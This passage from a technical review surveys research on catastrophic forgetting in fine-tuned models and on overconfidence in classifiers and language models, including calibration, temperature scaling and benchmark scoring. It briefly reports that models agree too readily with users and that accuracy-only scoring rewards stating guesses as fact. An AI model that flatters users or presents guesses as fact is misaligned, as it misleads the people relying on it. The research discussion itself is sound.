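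| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzle | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

On instruction following, the supervised models also learned more, so those two rows don't compare the methods at equal skill. In the other four rows, the models trained with reinforcement learning gained about as much as the supervised models or more, and lost almost nothing.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) similarly reports that large robot models forget little when they learn a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, but a great deal when they learn by supervised training. However, Harmon and colleagues found similar forgetting after both kinds of training in their survey of post-trained language models, so the advantage of reinforcement learning may not hold in every training pipeline.

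### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld's group looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whichever method caused it. The best candidate was the KL divergence between the model before and after fine-tuning:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model assigns to answer $y$ for input $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability after fine-tuning. The divergence is zero if these probabilities haven't changed, and large when the fine-tuned model assigns very little probability to answers that the starting model gave often. The researchers averaged it over inputs from the new task, so a developer can calculate it without old data.

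Testing the idea properly required far more runs than is practical with a language model, so the researchers built a toy problem. They gave a small network images of handwritten digits and counted its answer as correct if it named any even digit for an even image or any odd digit for an odd one. The network could therefore reach perfect accuracy in many different ways. The researchers first trained it on this task and on recognising items of clothing together. They then trained it on the digits alone and tracked how much it forgot about clothing.

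On the toy problem, a single curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$) for both reinforcement learning and supervised training. In the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71. Other predictors did much worse on the toy problem. Measures of how far the weights had moved had an $R^2$ of 0.34 to 0.58, even when the researchers weighted each change by its importance to the old task, as elastic weight consolidation does. Changes in the network's internal activity had an $R^2$ of at most about 0.55.

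The toy problem is simple enough that the researchers could also calculate the ideal labels, which make every answer right while staying as close as possible to the starting network. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, supervised training on answers from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. Both results suggest that reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the answers a model trains on, and that a supervised method can have it too.

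None of this rules out overwriting. In the toy network, the training steps that changed the outputs most also pointed most directly towards a higher loss on clothing. KL divergence may simply indicate how strongly the new training disturbs weights that the old task depends on. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why larger shifts on the new task damage old skills, and they don't know whether the relation holds in the largest models.

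### Why a model's own outputs keep changes small

The two methods minimise similar-looking losses:

$$L_{\text{supervised}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\beta}\bigl[\log \pi(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

$$L_{\text{reinforcement}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

In the first, the answers $y$ come from an outside source $\pi_\beta$. In the second, they come from the model itself, and the advantage $A$ is positive for answers that score above the model's average on that input and negative for those that score below it. Researchers call training on a model's own current outputs "on-policy".

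Suppose the starting network, shown a 4, answers "4" with probability 40%, "0" with 20%, and some odd digit with the remaining 40%. Both "4" and "0" count as right because both are even. If one draws many answers from the network and keeps only the right ones, about twice as many will be "4" as "0". A network that learns to match these answers will give "4" with probability 67% and "0" with 33%. A supervised data set might instead label every even image "0", which raises the probability of "0" from 20% to 100%. Both networks are now always right, but the second has moved much further from the starting network.

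The difference follows from a short identity. If $q$ is any distribution that puts all its probability on right answers, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid \text{right})\bigr) - \log \pi_0(\text{right})$$

The last term depends only on the starting model. The first term on the right is zero only when $q$ keeps the starting model's proportions among the right answers, as filtering its samples does. In the example, this smallest possible divergence is $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51, while the "always 0" solution has a divergence of $-\log 0.2$, or 1.61.

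Shenfeld and colleagues extended this to prove that repeated steps of reinforcement learning lead to the closest model that is always right. The proof assumes that each step fits the filtered answers almost exactly, and it covers a mathematically convenient family of models that generally doesn't include neural networks. It also measures the divergence in the opposite direction from their best predictor of forgetting. That matters little on the toy problem, where the divergence used in the proof predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

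Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training by making wrong answers less likely. To separate this effect from that of training on the model's own answers, the group trained the 3-billion-weight model on chemistry with four methods. One used the model's own answers, both right and wrong, and another used only its right answers. The other two used outside answers, one with wrong answers included and one without. The model forgot less when trained on its own answers, and adding wrong answers made little difference.

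### How fresh the answers must be

*Retaining by Doing* also attributes the benefit to on-policy data. Its experiments tested two other features of reinforcement learning: a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which many versions include, and the comparison of answers with an average. Removing the penalty changed little, except in Llama models learning to follow instructions. An older, simpler algorithm without the comparison learned less than the modern one but forgot similarly little.

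Generating answers at every step takes a lot of computation, so Chen, Razin and colleagues tried generating them less often. In the version that needed the least, the starting model answered every question once, before training, and then trained on only the correct answers. It still forgot severely. When the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training reached the same skill with little or no forgetting.

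The version that uses the least compute failed, which is surprising given the identity above. Right answers from the starting model are samples from the closest distribution that is always right, so training on them should hardly change the model. Yet the 1-billion-weight Llama model changed a lot. Its KL divergence on general knowledge was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for reinforcement learning, and it lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3. The likely reason is that the data held at most five answers per question, and the model trained on them twice. Training repeatedly on a few fixed texts can push a model towards those exact texts and away from the broader distribution they came from. New samples counteract this because they come from the model's current distribution.

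### A second explanation: separate peaks

*Retaining by Doing* explains the benefit of on-policy data differently, using the peaks, or modes, of a distribution over possible answers. Suppose that one peak represents old skills and another the new task. Supervised training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the ideal model. This divergence is very large if the trained model gives almost no probability to an answer that the ideal model gives some probability, so the trained model spreads out to cover every peak. Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which allows the model to concentrate its probability on one peak and leave out another. This reasoning suggests that reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting, as many researchers expected.

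The group simulated the supervised and reinforcement objectives with simple bell curves. When the model had only one peak, the supervised objective forgot less, as expected. By the time the model overlapped well with the new task, the supervised objective had lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old task, and the reinforcement objective had lost 0.70. But when the model started with two peaks, the reinforcement objective moved the second peak onto the new task and left the old peak mostly unchanged. The supervised objective took probability from the old peak to cover the new task, and lost 0.12 of the old overlap. A large language model is presumably more like the second case because it has many skills.

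In the simulation, training with the reinforcement objective also began to cause forgetting as the researchers moved the new task further from both starting peaks. A model can only reinforce answers that it sometimes produces, so on-policy training is harder when the new task is far from what the model already does.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) objects that the two objectives in the simulation differed in their targets as well as in the direction of the divergence. The supervised objective fitted only data from the new task, while the reinforcement objective fitted a mixture that included the old behaviour. This weakens the simulation as an explanation but doesn't affect the measurements on real language models.

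### The dispute over KL divergence

The two groups agree about on-policy data but not about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. Reinforcement learning produced the least of both, as Shenfeld's group would predict, but among the supervised runs, lower divergence sometimes came with more forgetting. When the 1-billion-weight Llama model learned general knowledge from the larger model's answers, its divergence was 48.4 and it lost 28.9 points. When it learned from its own initial answers, its divergence was 39.3 and it lost 34.6 points.

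The overall correlation is hard to interpret because it combines tasks with very different typical divergences. On the arithmetic puzzle, the same model's divergence with its own initial answers was 796.7, twenty times the figure for general knowledge, yet its loss was smaller. KL divergence could still be a good predictor within each task.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested how KL divergence correlates with forgetting within each data set. They fine-tuned language models on invented news stories and on biomedical articles, then measured losses in instruction following and mathematics. All four correlations were positive on the news stories (0.22 to 0.54), but three of the four were negative on the biomedical articles (−0.40 to −0.55).

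Each of these correlations rests on only six values, as the researchers point out. With six values, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the eight does. The biomedical articles also caused less forgetting, with the Llama model's instruction-following score at 85.25% both before and after ordinary fine-tuning. The reversal is therefore weak evidence against the relation, though the support for it from the news stories is equally weak.

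Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found a clearer exception in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, where reinforcement learning preserved more old skills than supervised training despite a larger KL divergence. They also identified the attention heads (small components that move information between words) that the original model used for chemistry questions. The model still used about 68% of these heads after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after supervised training. But the researchers studied only one model, and they ran reinforcement learning on top of the supervised model instead of starting both from the same point.

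The evidence that on-policy data reduces forgetting is stronger than the evidence for a general law linking forgetting to KL divergence. In experiments, models forgot less when they were trained on on-policy data instead. The support for the KL law is mostly a correlation, which is strong in a toy problem and less consistent in language models, although the experiment with ideal labels provides some causal evidence.

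On-policy training can also be hard to apply. A news article, for example, contains no question with a right answer to reward, so reinforcement learning can't be used on it directly. Padmanabhan's group tried having the model rewrite each document in its own words before training on it, but this didn't help. Their 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 80.7% on instruction following before training, 65.8% after ordinary training on the news stories and 63.9% after training on its rewrites instead.

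They had more success with a method that keeps the model close to its own predictions. A frozen copy of the model reads the first part of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model in training must match those predictions without seeing the first part, so it has to absorb the content. The researchers compared methods at settings that limited the loss in instruction following, mathematics and programming to about five points each. The Qwen model answered 44.2% of questions about the news correctly with this method and 36.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

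### Replay text that the model writes itself

Replay, the classical remedy, needs old training data, which few companies publish for their language models. But a language model can generate text that resembles its training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) nearly eliminated forgetting by replaying such text.

Before new training begins, they freeze a copy of the model and sample text from it. The total loss is then

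$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the old behaviour counts. The replay term can be the ordinary loss for predicting the next token of the sampled text. It can also be the KL divergence between the frozen copy's predictions and those of the model in training, which uses the copy's probabilities for every possible next token instead of only the token that it happened to pick. Both versions push in the same direction on average when the text comes from the model, but the KL version is less noisy.

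In a first test, a model with 2 million weights learned to add, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and finally to do a variant of addition. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one, but it forgot nothing with self-generated replay. In a second test, a model with 205 million weights trained on general web text and then on mathematical text. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting and worked as well on generated text as on the real training data.

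Chatbots pose another difficulty because they usually learn to produce replies, not the questions that prompt them. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model, only the marker that opens a text, and it produced text resembling its original training data, including a medical abstract, an article on Cinderella and some computer code. They then trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and tested it on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores, but adding the KL penalty on self-generated text almost eliminated the decline.

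The effect of replay also depended on the training objective. With the KL penalty, replaying text from another developer's public training data worked as well as replaying the model's own text, but the same public text caused more forgetting than no replay when the model was trained on it with the ordinary next-token loss. This is probably because training with the next-token loss makes the model learn the unfamiliar text as another new task, while the KL penalty only keeps its predictions from changing much.

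Replay can also save training time. Small training steps reduce forgetting, but a model needs proportionally more of them. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use large steps without the forgetting these normally cause.

### When a model has no room left

A model can store only a limited amount of information, whatever data it is trained on. Marek's group cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits per weight for modern language models. Developers who want the best model for a given training budget use roughly 7 to 20 tokens of text per weight. Those who want a small, cheap-to-run model train it for much longer, in some cases on 60,000 tokens per weight.

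To see what happens near the limit, the researchers trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens of text, or about 17,000 per weight. At 4 bits per weight, it could store only 3 megabytes. They then trained it on Spanish, with a KL penalty to protect its English. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without losing English, but whenever the heavily trained model improved in one language, it got worse in the other. It learned Spanish when the penalty was weak but forgot a great deal of English, and it failed to reach the target level in Spanish when the penalty was strong.

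Among models of different sizes that predicted their original training text equally well, the larger ones forgot less, with or without replay. Replay made a bigger difference than size. The effect of size seems to conflict with Shenfeld's group's finding that supervised training had the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. But those experiments did not hold initial performance equal, and they used much larger models, which may have had spare capacity.

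The result qualifies the earlier point that networks can learn old and new tasks together when training alternates between examples of each. This applies to a network with spare capacity, which forgets because of how it is trained. Once a network is full, some loss is unavoidable. It is unclear how close today's commercial models are to being full. Most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, and most involved only one new task. The researchers also inferred spare capacity from size and performance instead of measuring how much information the models stored.

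### Low-rank adapters

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adapters, known as LoRA, to save memory. The method freezes each original table of weights $W$ and trains a small correction, so that the model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow table and $A$ a short, wide one. For a square table with 4,096 rows and a correction of rank 16, training changes about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Because the original weights stay in place, one might expect the model to forget less.

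Marek and colleagues found the opposite. In their 205-million-weight model, LoRA learned less of the new mathematical text than full fine-tuning and forgot more of the old text. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports severe forgetting with LoRA, in models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Replaying text similar to the original training data and adding a KL penalty nearly eliminated this forgetting.

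Padmanabhan's group had better results with LoRA. After training on the news stories, their 7-billion-weight Qwen model still scored 75.9% on instruction following, ten points higher than with full fine-tuning. But it learned less, answering 35.6% of the news questions correctly, compared with 40.9% with full fine-tuning. All three studies are consistent with the idea that LoRA does not guarantee retention. Its correction contains few numbers but can still change a model's outputs considerably, because it is added to the same frozen weights on every input, old or new.

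### Can continual backpropagation cure forgetting?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has made the most sweeping claim that forgetting is avoidable. He considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation, according to the summary of a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Constantin (2026) reported in July 2026, in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, that Sutton was leaving the programmer John Carmack's company, Keen, to build AI that learns in real time. Sutton co-founded his new company, Oak Lab, with a former student, Khurram Javed.

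Ordinary training gives each unit random weights once, at the start. Continual backpropagation also resets some units throughout training. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025) describes how the method scores each unit by how much it contributes to the network, then gives low-scoring units new starting values so they can learn something new.

That paper calls the algorithm a remedy for forgetting, but Sutton and colleagues developed it to address loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes bad at learning new things. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) describes this loss as a long-term change in which the network can no longer adapt its features or create new ones. Forgetting affects skills the network has already learned. Sutton has also treated the two as separate problems, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*.

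A network can forget old tasks while still learning new ones well, or forget little while learning new ones less well. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) measured plasticity as average accuracy on each task immediately after learning it. On a standard set of small images, a network trained with ordinary fine-tuning had 97.2% plasticity but also 97.2% forgetting. A replay-based method called iCaRL had only 1.5% forgetting but 75.8% plasticity. Restoring a network's ability to learn therefore doesn't by itself protect what it has already learned.

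Resetting units could even harm performance on earlier tasks. If the algorithm scores units on current data, a unit that only an earlier task uses will look unimportant during later training, and resetting it would destroy what it stored.

Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning*, compared continual backpropagation with ordinary training, a simple penalty on large weights, and elastic weight consolidation, over sequences of up to 30 tasks. They measured how far a network's final layer becomes misaligned with the features it receives. In a well-trained classifier, the final-layer weights for "cat" point in the same direction as the average internal pattern that cat pictures produce. Later training moves that pattern, and the final-layer weights may not change to match. The misalignment kept rising with ordinary training, but with continual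 backpropagation it rose over the first few tasks and then levelled off at a much lower value. The simple penalty on large weights had the same effect as continual backpropagation.

This gives Sutton some support, since such drift can contribute to forgetting. But alignment is a poor measure of forgetting. A network that trained on all the tasks together, and so had no earlier tasks to forget, was more misaligned than the one with continual backpropagation. Elastic weight consolidation, which is known to reduce forgetting, also showed a steady rise in misalignment. So the improvement in alignment doesn't establish that continual backpropagation preserves old skills, let alone cures forgetting. The evidence for replay is stronger, because Marek and colleagues measured old skills directly.

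*The OaK Architecture* (2025), published by the Canadian AI institute Amii, describes Sutton's wider proposal, in which every weight would have its own step size that the system would learn as it goes. A weight with a step size near zero barely changes, so the system could protect old knowledge much as elastic weight consolidation does. But it would have the same difficulty working out which weights the old skills need.

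## The view that overconfidence is trained in

Many researchers argue that models are overconfident even on familiar inputs because training and testing reward high confidence, including where the model is likely to be wrong. The argument is mainly about the loss function for classifiers, and about the later stages of training and the way tests are scored for language models.

### How a classifier's loss rewards extra confidence

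Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, the loss depends only on the gap $m$ between the correct class's logit and the other one:

$$L = -\log p = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = -(1-p)$$

The answer is right whenever the logit gap $m$ is above zero. But the probability $p$ assigned to the right answer never quite reaches 1, so the slope of the loss never reaches zero, and training keeps widening the gap after the answer is right. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 lowers the loss without changing any answers.

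The extra confidence increases the loss on new examples that the network gets wrong. Suppose a network gets every training example right but only 90% of new ones, and the gap between its two logits always has the same size, $m$. When the network is wrong, the wrong class has the larger logit and the loss is $\log(1+e^{m})$, which grows with $m$.

| Gap between logits | Confidence | Loss on training examples | Loss on new examples |
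|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.602 |

Accuracy on new examples is 90% in every row. The loss on those examples is lowest when confidence is also 90%, but the training loss keeps falling as confidence rises above 90%.

Cross-entropy is a sound measure when data is unlimited, because it is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies. Overconfidence comes from training repeatedly on a limited set of examples that the network already gets right, because 100% confidence is accurate for those examples.

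A 2005 study found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared an older 5-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The newer network was more accurate but less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165, against 0.049 for the older one.

Researchers found that late in the training of a 110-layer network, its cross-entropy on test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting the loss but not the classification error, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

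Calibration also got worse with more layers, wider layers and less weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. Weight decay discourages large logits, so it should limit this kind of overconfidence. In the experiments, calibration kept improving as the penalty grew well past the value that gave the best accuracy. The researchers did not claim to have proved that any of these factors caused the miscalibration.

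### Temperature scaling

If training has mostly made the logits too large, shrinking them with temperature scaling should fix the confidence. With a temperature of $T$, the probabilities become

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In the two-class example, a gap of 6 gives 99.8% confidence, while a gap of 2.2 would give 90%, matching the accuracy. Setting $T = 6/2.2 \approx 2.7$ therefore brings confidence down to 90%. For logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in "cat" from 84% to 63%, but the answer is still cat. In a real network the gaps vary from one input to the next, so developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples held back from training.

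On CIFAR-100, this one number cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. For a network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.020. More flexible corrections often did worse. One that fitted a table of numbers raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 0.255 because it overfitted the held-back examples.

The success of temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number, suggests that most of the miscalibration came from logits that were too large overall, as the training explanation predicts. However, the method assumes that future inputs resemble the held-out examples used to choose that number. On inputs far from the training data, the network's architecture also affects its overconfidence.

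### Newer image models were better calibrated

Guo's results seemed to imply that overconfidence would grow as networks became larger and more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families and found no such trend. Two recent designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were more accurate and better calibrated than earlier networks, even after temperature scaling. Unlike those networks, they don't rely on convolutions, which apply the same small filter across an image.

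The amount of training data did not explain the difference in calibration. For one older-style network, the ECE after temperature scaling was about 0.018 whether its initial training used 1.3 million images or 300 million. Model size did not explain it either, because larger models within most families were slightly worse calibrated. The researchers suspected that the network's design was responsible.

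This is a good objection to the idea that greater accuracy necessarily brings overconfidence. It is less damaging to the account of how the loss raises confidence. Minderer's group also found that longer initial training made models more accurate and worse calibrated, as that account predicts.

### Language models before and after post-training

A language model's initial training, which produces what researchers call a base model, leaves less room for this kind of overfitting because the model sees most of its text only a few times. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also gives a mathematical reason to expect base models to be fairly well calibrated. If a model gives too much total probability to the texts whose individual probabilities are above some cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, so training should already have done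 it. This guarantees only a weak form of calibration, at a single cut-off.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plots the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, but its calibration was noticeably worse after post-training with reinforcement learning.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the same effect in six open models. It used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and counted the probability a model gave to each of the four options, not only the one it chose.

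| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The post-trained models answered in the usual chat format, which might itself have raised their expected calibration error (ECE), so the researchers also ran them without it. Post-training alone raised the ECE by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added only 0.027.

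Reinforcement learning can have this effect even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Suppose that, on questions of a certain kind, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Next-token training teaches a model to give A with a probability of 60%. Now suppose that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A model that gives A with probability $q$ earns on average

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

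which is highest at $q = 1$. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. The common penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the effect. Rewards are often inaccurate as well. Sanz-Guerrero's group cites a 2025 study which found that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, tend to favour confident replies whether or not they are correct.

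Some of the overconfidence arises during preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kinds of answers that raters prefer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) examined four open models with copies released after each stage of post-training. Average overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was 9.3 percentage points higher after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning, while accuracy barely changed. After temperature scaling, the two stages had almost the same calibration error, so preference training seems to have inflated the logits much as long training does in a classifier.

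In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the predictions at each layer of the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. When the two versions chose the same answer, their predictions were similar at every layer, but the post-trained version ended up more confident. When they chose different answers, their predictions separated sharply at one of the middle layers.

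The researchers then used the base model to correct the calibration of its post-trained version. Using questions but no answer key, they chose a temperature that brought the two models' behaviour closer together. ECE fell from 0.108 to 0.029 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.167 to 0.024 for Qwen2.5 14B, and from 0.238 to 0.052 for Gemma 3 27B. For Qwen2.5 14B, a temperature fitted with the correct answers did hardly any better, at 0.023.

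### More confidence in answers presented as the model's own

In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported another source of overconfidence. They showed a model a question and one of the four options, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They then measured its confidence in three ways: the probability of the word "true", a stated percentage, and a phrase chosen from a range between "very low" and "very high".

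On average, the six open models were 16, 18 and 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared as their own. In GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. It added up to between about 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. The effect also appeared on arithmetic problems and open-ended questions.

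Language models often agree too readily with their users, which would have produced the opposite result. The researchers suggest that having given an answer is evidence for it, since a model that favoured another answer would have given that one. In the experiment, though, the researchers presented all four options in turn, so the models had not chosen the answers. Some prompts also asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so the wording may account for part of the gap.

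The finding suggests an easy partial remedy, which is to present a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be right. This lowered the average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the measure.

### Tests that reward guessing

A model can also be overconfident in what it writes, by stating a guess as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

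Initial training makes some of these errors likely. Text about a person's birthday usually continues with a date, so a base model that has never seen the right date spreads its probability over many dates, and it may be well calibrated in that sense. But it has to produce text, and the resulting sentence states one date without a sign of doubt.

Kalai's group proved that for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data, apart from some small terms. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

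Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. The researchers argue that the way tests are usually scored discourages this. A right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy however small $p$ is. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

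Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so the incentive can affect the models that reach the public. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a later version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained much more often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

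Penalising wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the average score for answering is

$$p - L(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 3/4. An answer with a 90% chance of being right is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average, one with a 75% chance is worth nothing, and one with a 50% chance loses a point.

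In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of the other 40. It can answer all 100 or only those 60.

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | No answer | Usual score | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 66 | 34 | 0 | 66 | −36 |
| Answer only above 75% | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54 | 36 |

Kalai's group wants the main benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state them in the question, so that a model can adjust how often it answers. Benchmarks could instead reward abstaining, since giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer produces the same 75% threshold.

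One experiment illustrated the problem with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. The experiment shows that accuracy, the usual score, favours guessing over abstaining, but it doesn't show how much of the models' overconfidence comes from that score.

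### Objections to the scoring argument

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, argues that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to what some critics say, because a model can always abstain. It also rejects the claim that hallucination will disappear as models become more accurate, since some questions have no answer that anyone could find and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. Web search helps with many questions, but when a search finds nothing, the usual scoring still favors guessing over abstaining.

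The right penalty also depends on the situation. An invented meaning for an acronym usually does little harm, while a wrong capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues agree and see this as a reason to state the penalty openly, since a good model should be able to follow any threshold. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers and how serious an error is.

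Some tests already give credit for abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) names AA-Omniscience and FACTS as examples, and lists several training methods that score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Kalai's group doubts that a few such tests can outweigh the many that reward guessing.

A more practical problem is that models may not account for a penalty even when the question states it. Moon tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The prompt offered 75% credit for abstaining, and every version scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question. When Moon added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%. But raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding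 to the prompt's wording rather than the stakes.

The models' internal signals contained some of the information needed to decide when to answer. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, recalibrated the resulting probability on labelled questions, and applied the threshold with a separate program. This method answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, and 4% at 90%. At 50% it clearly outscored the models' own decisions. But when Moon fitted the recalibration on one set of questions and applied it to another, the method scored lower at a threshold of 75% than always abstaining.

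Training models to respect confidence thresholds gave mixed results. Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on thresholds of 50% and 90%. At an untrained threshold of 30%, it answered only 17% of questions, compared with 31% at the stricter 50% threshold. Similar training worked better on a Qwen model, which scored higher at an untrained threshold of 75% than it would have by always abstaining. Moon also cites a 2025 study in which models that were each trained for a single fixed penalty did better than a threshold applied from outside the model when penalties were high.

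The scoring argument is about the rewards that shape a model before anyone uses it, so these results don't refute it. But they suggest that adding a rule to the prompt will not be enough, at least for small models. In Kalai's case study, the four larger models did abstain more as the threshold rose, but Moon notes that all four would have scored better at thresholds of 75% and 90% by never answering.

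### Forecasting as a test

If scoring causes overconfidence, AI systems should be less overconfident when the score depends on their probabilities. Forecasting tournaments test this, because entrants give a probability for each event and the scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

AI forecasters have improved quickly. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professionals led the ten best bots by 20 points in a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The gap had nearly closed by Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar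 result against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. That comparison is less direct because the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate.

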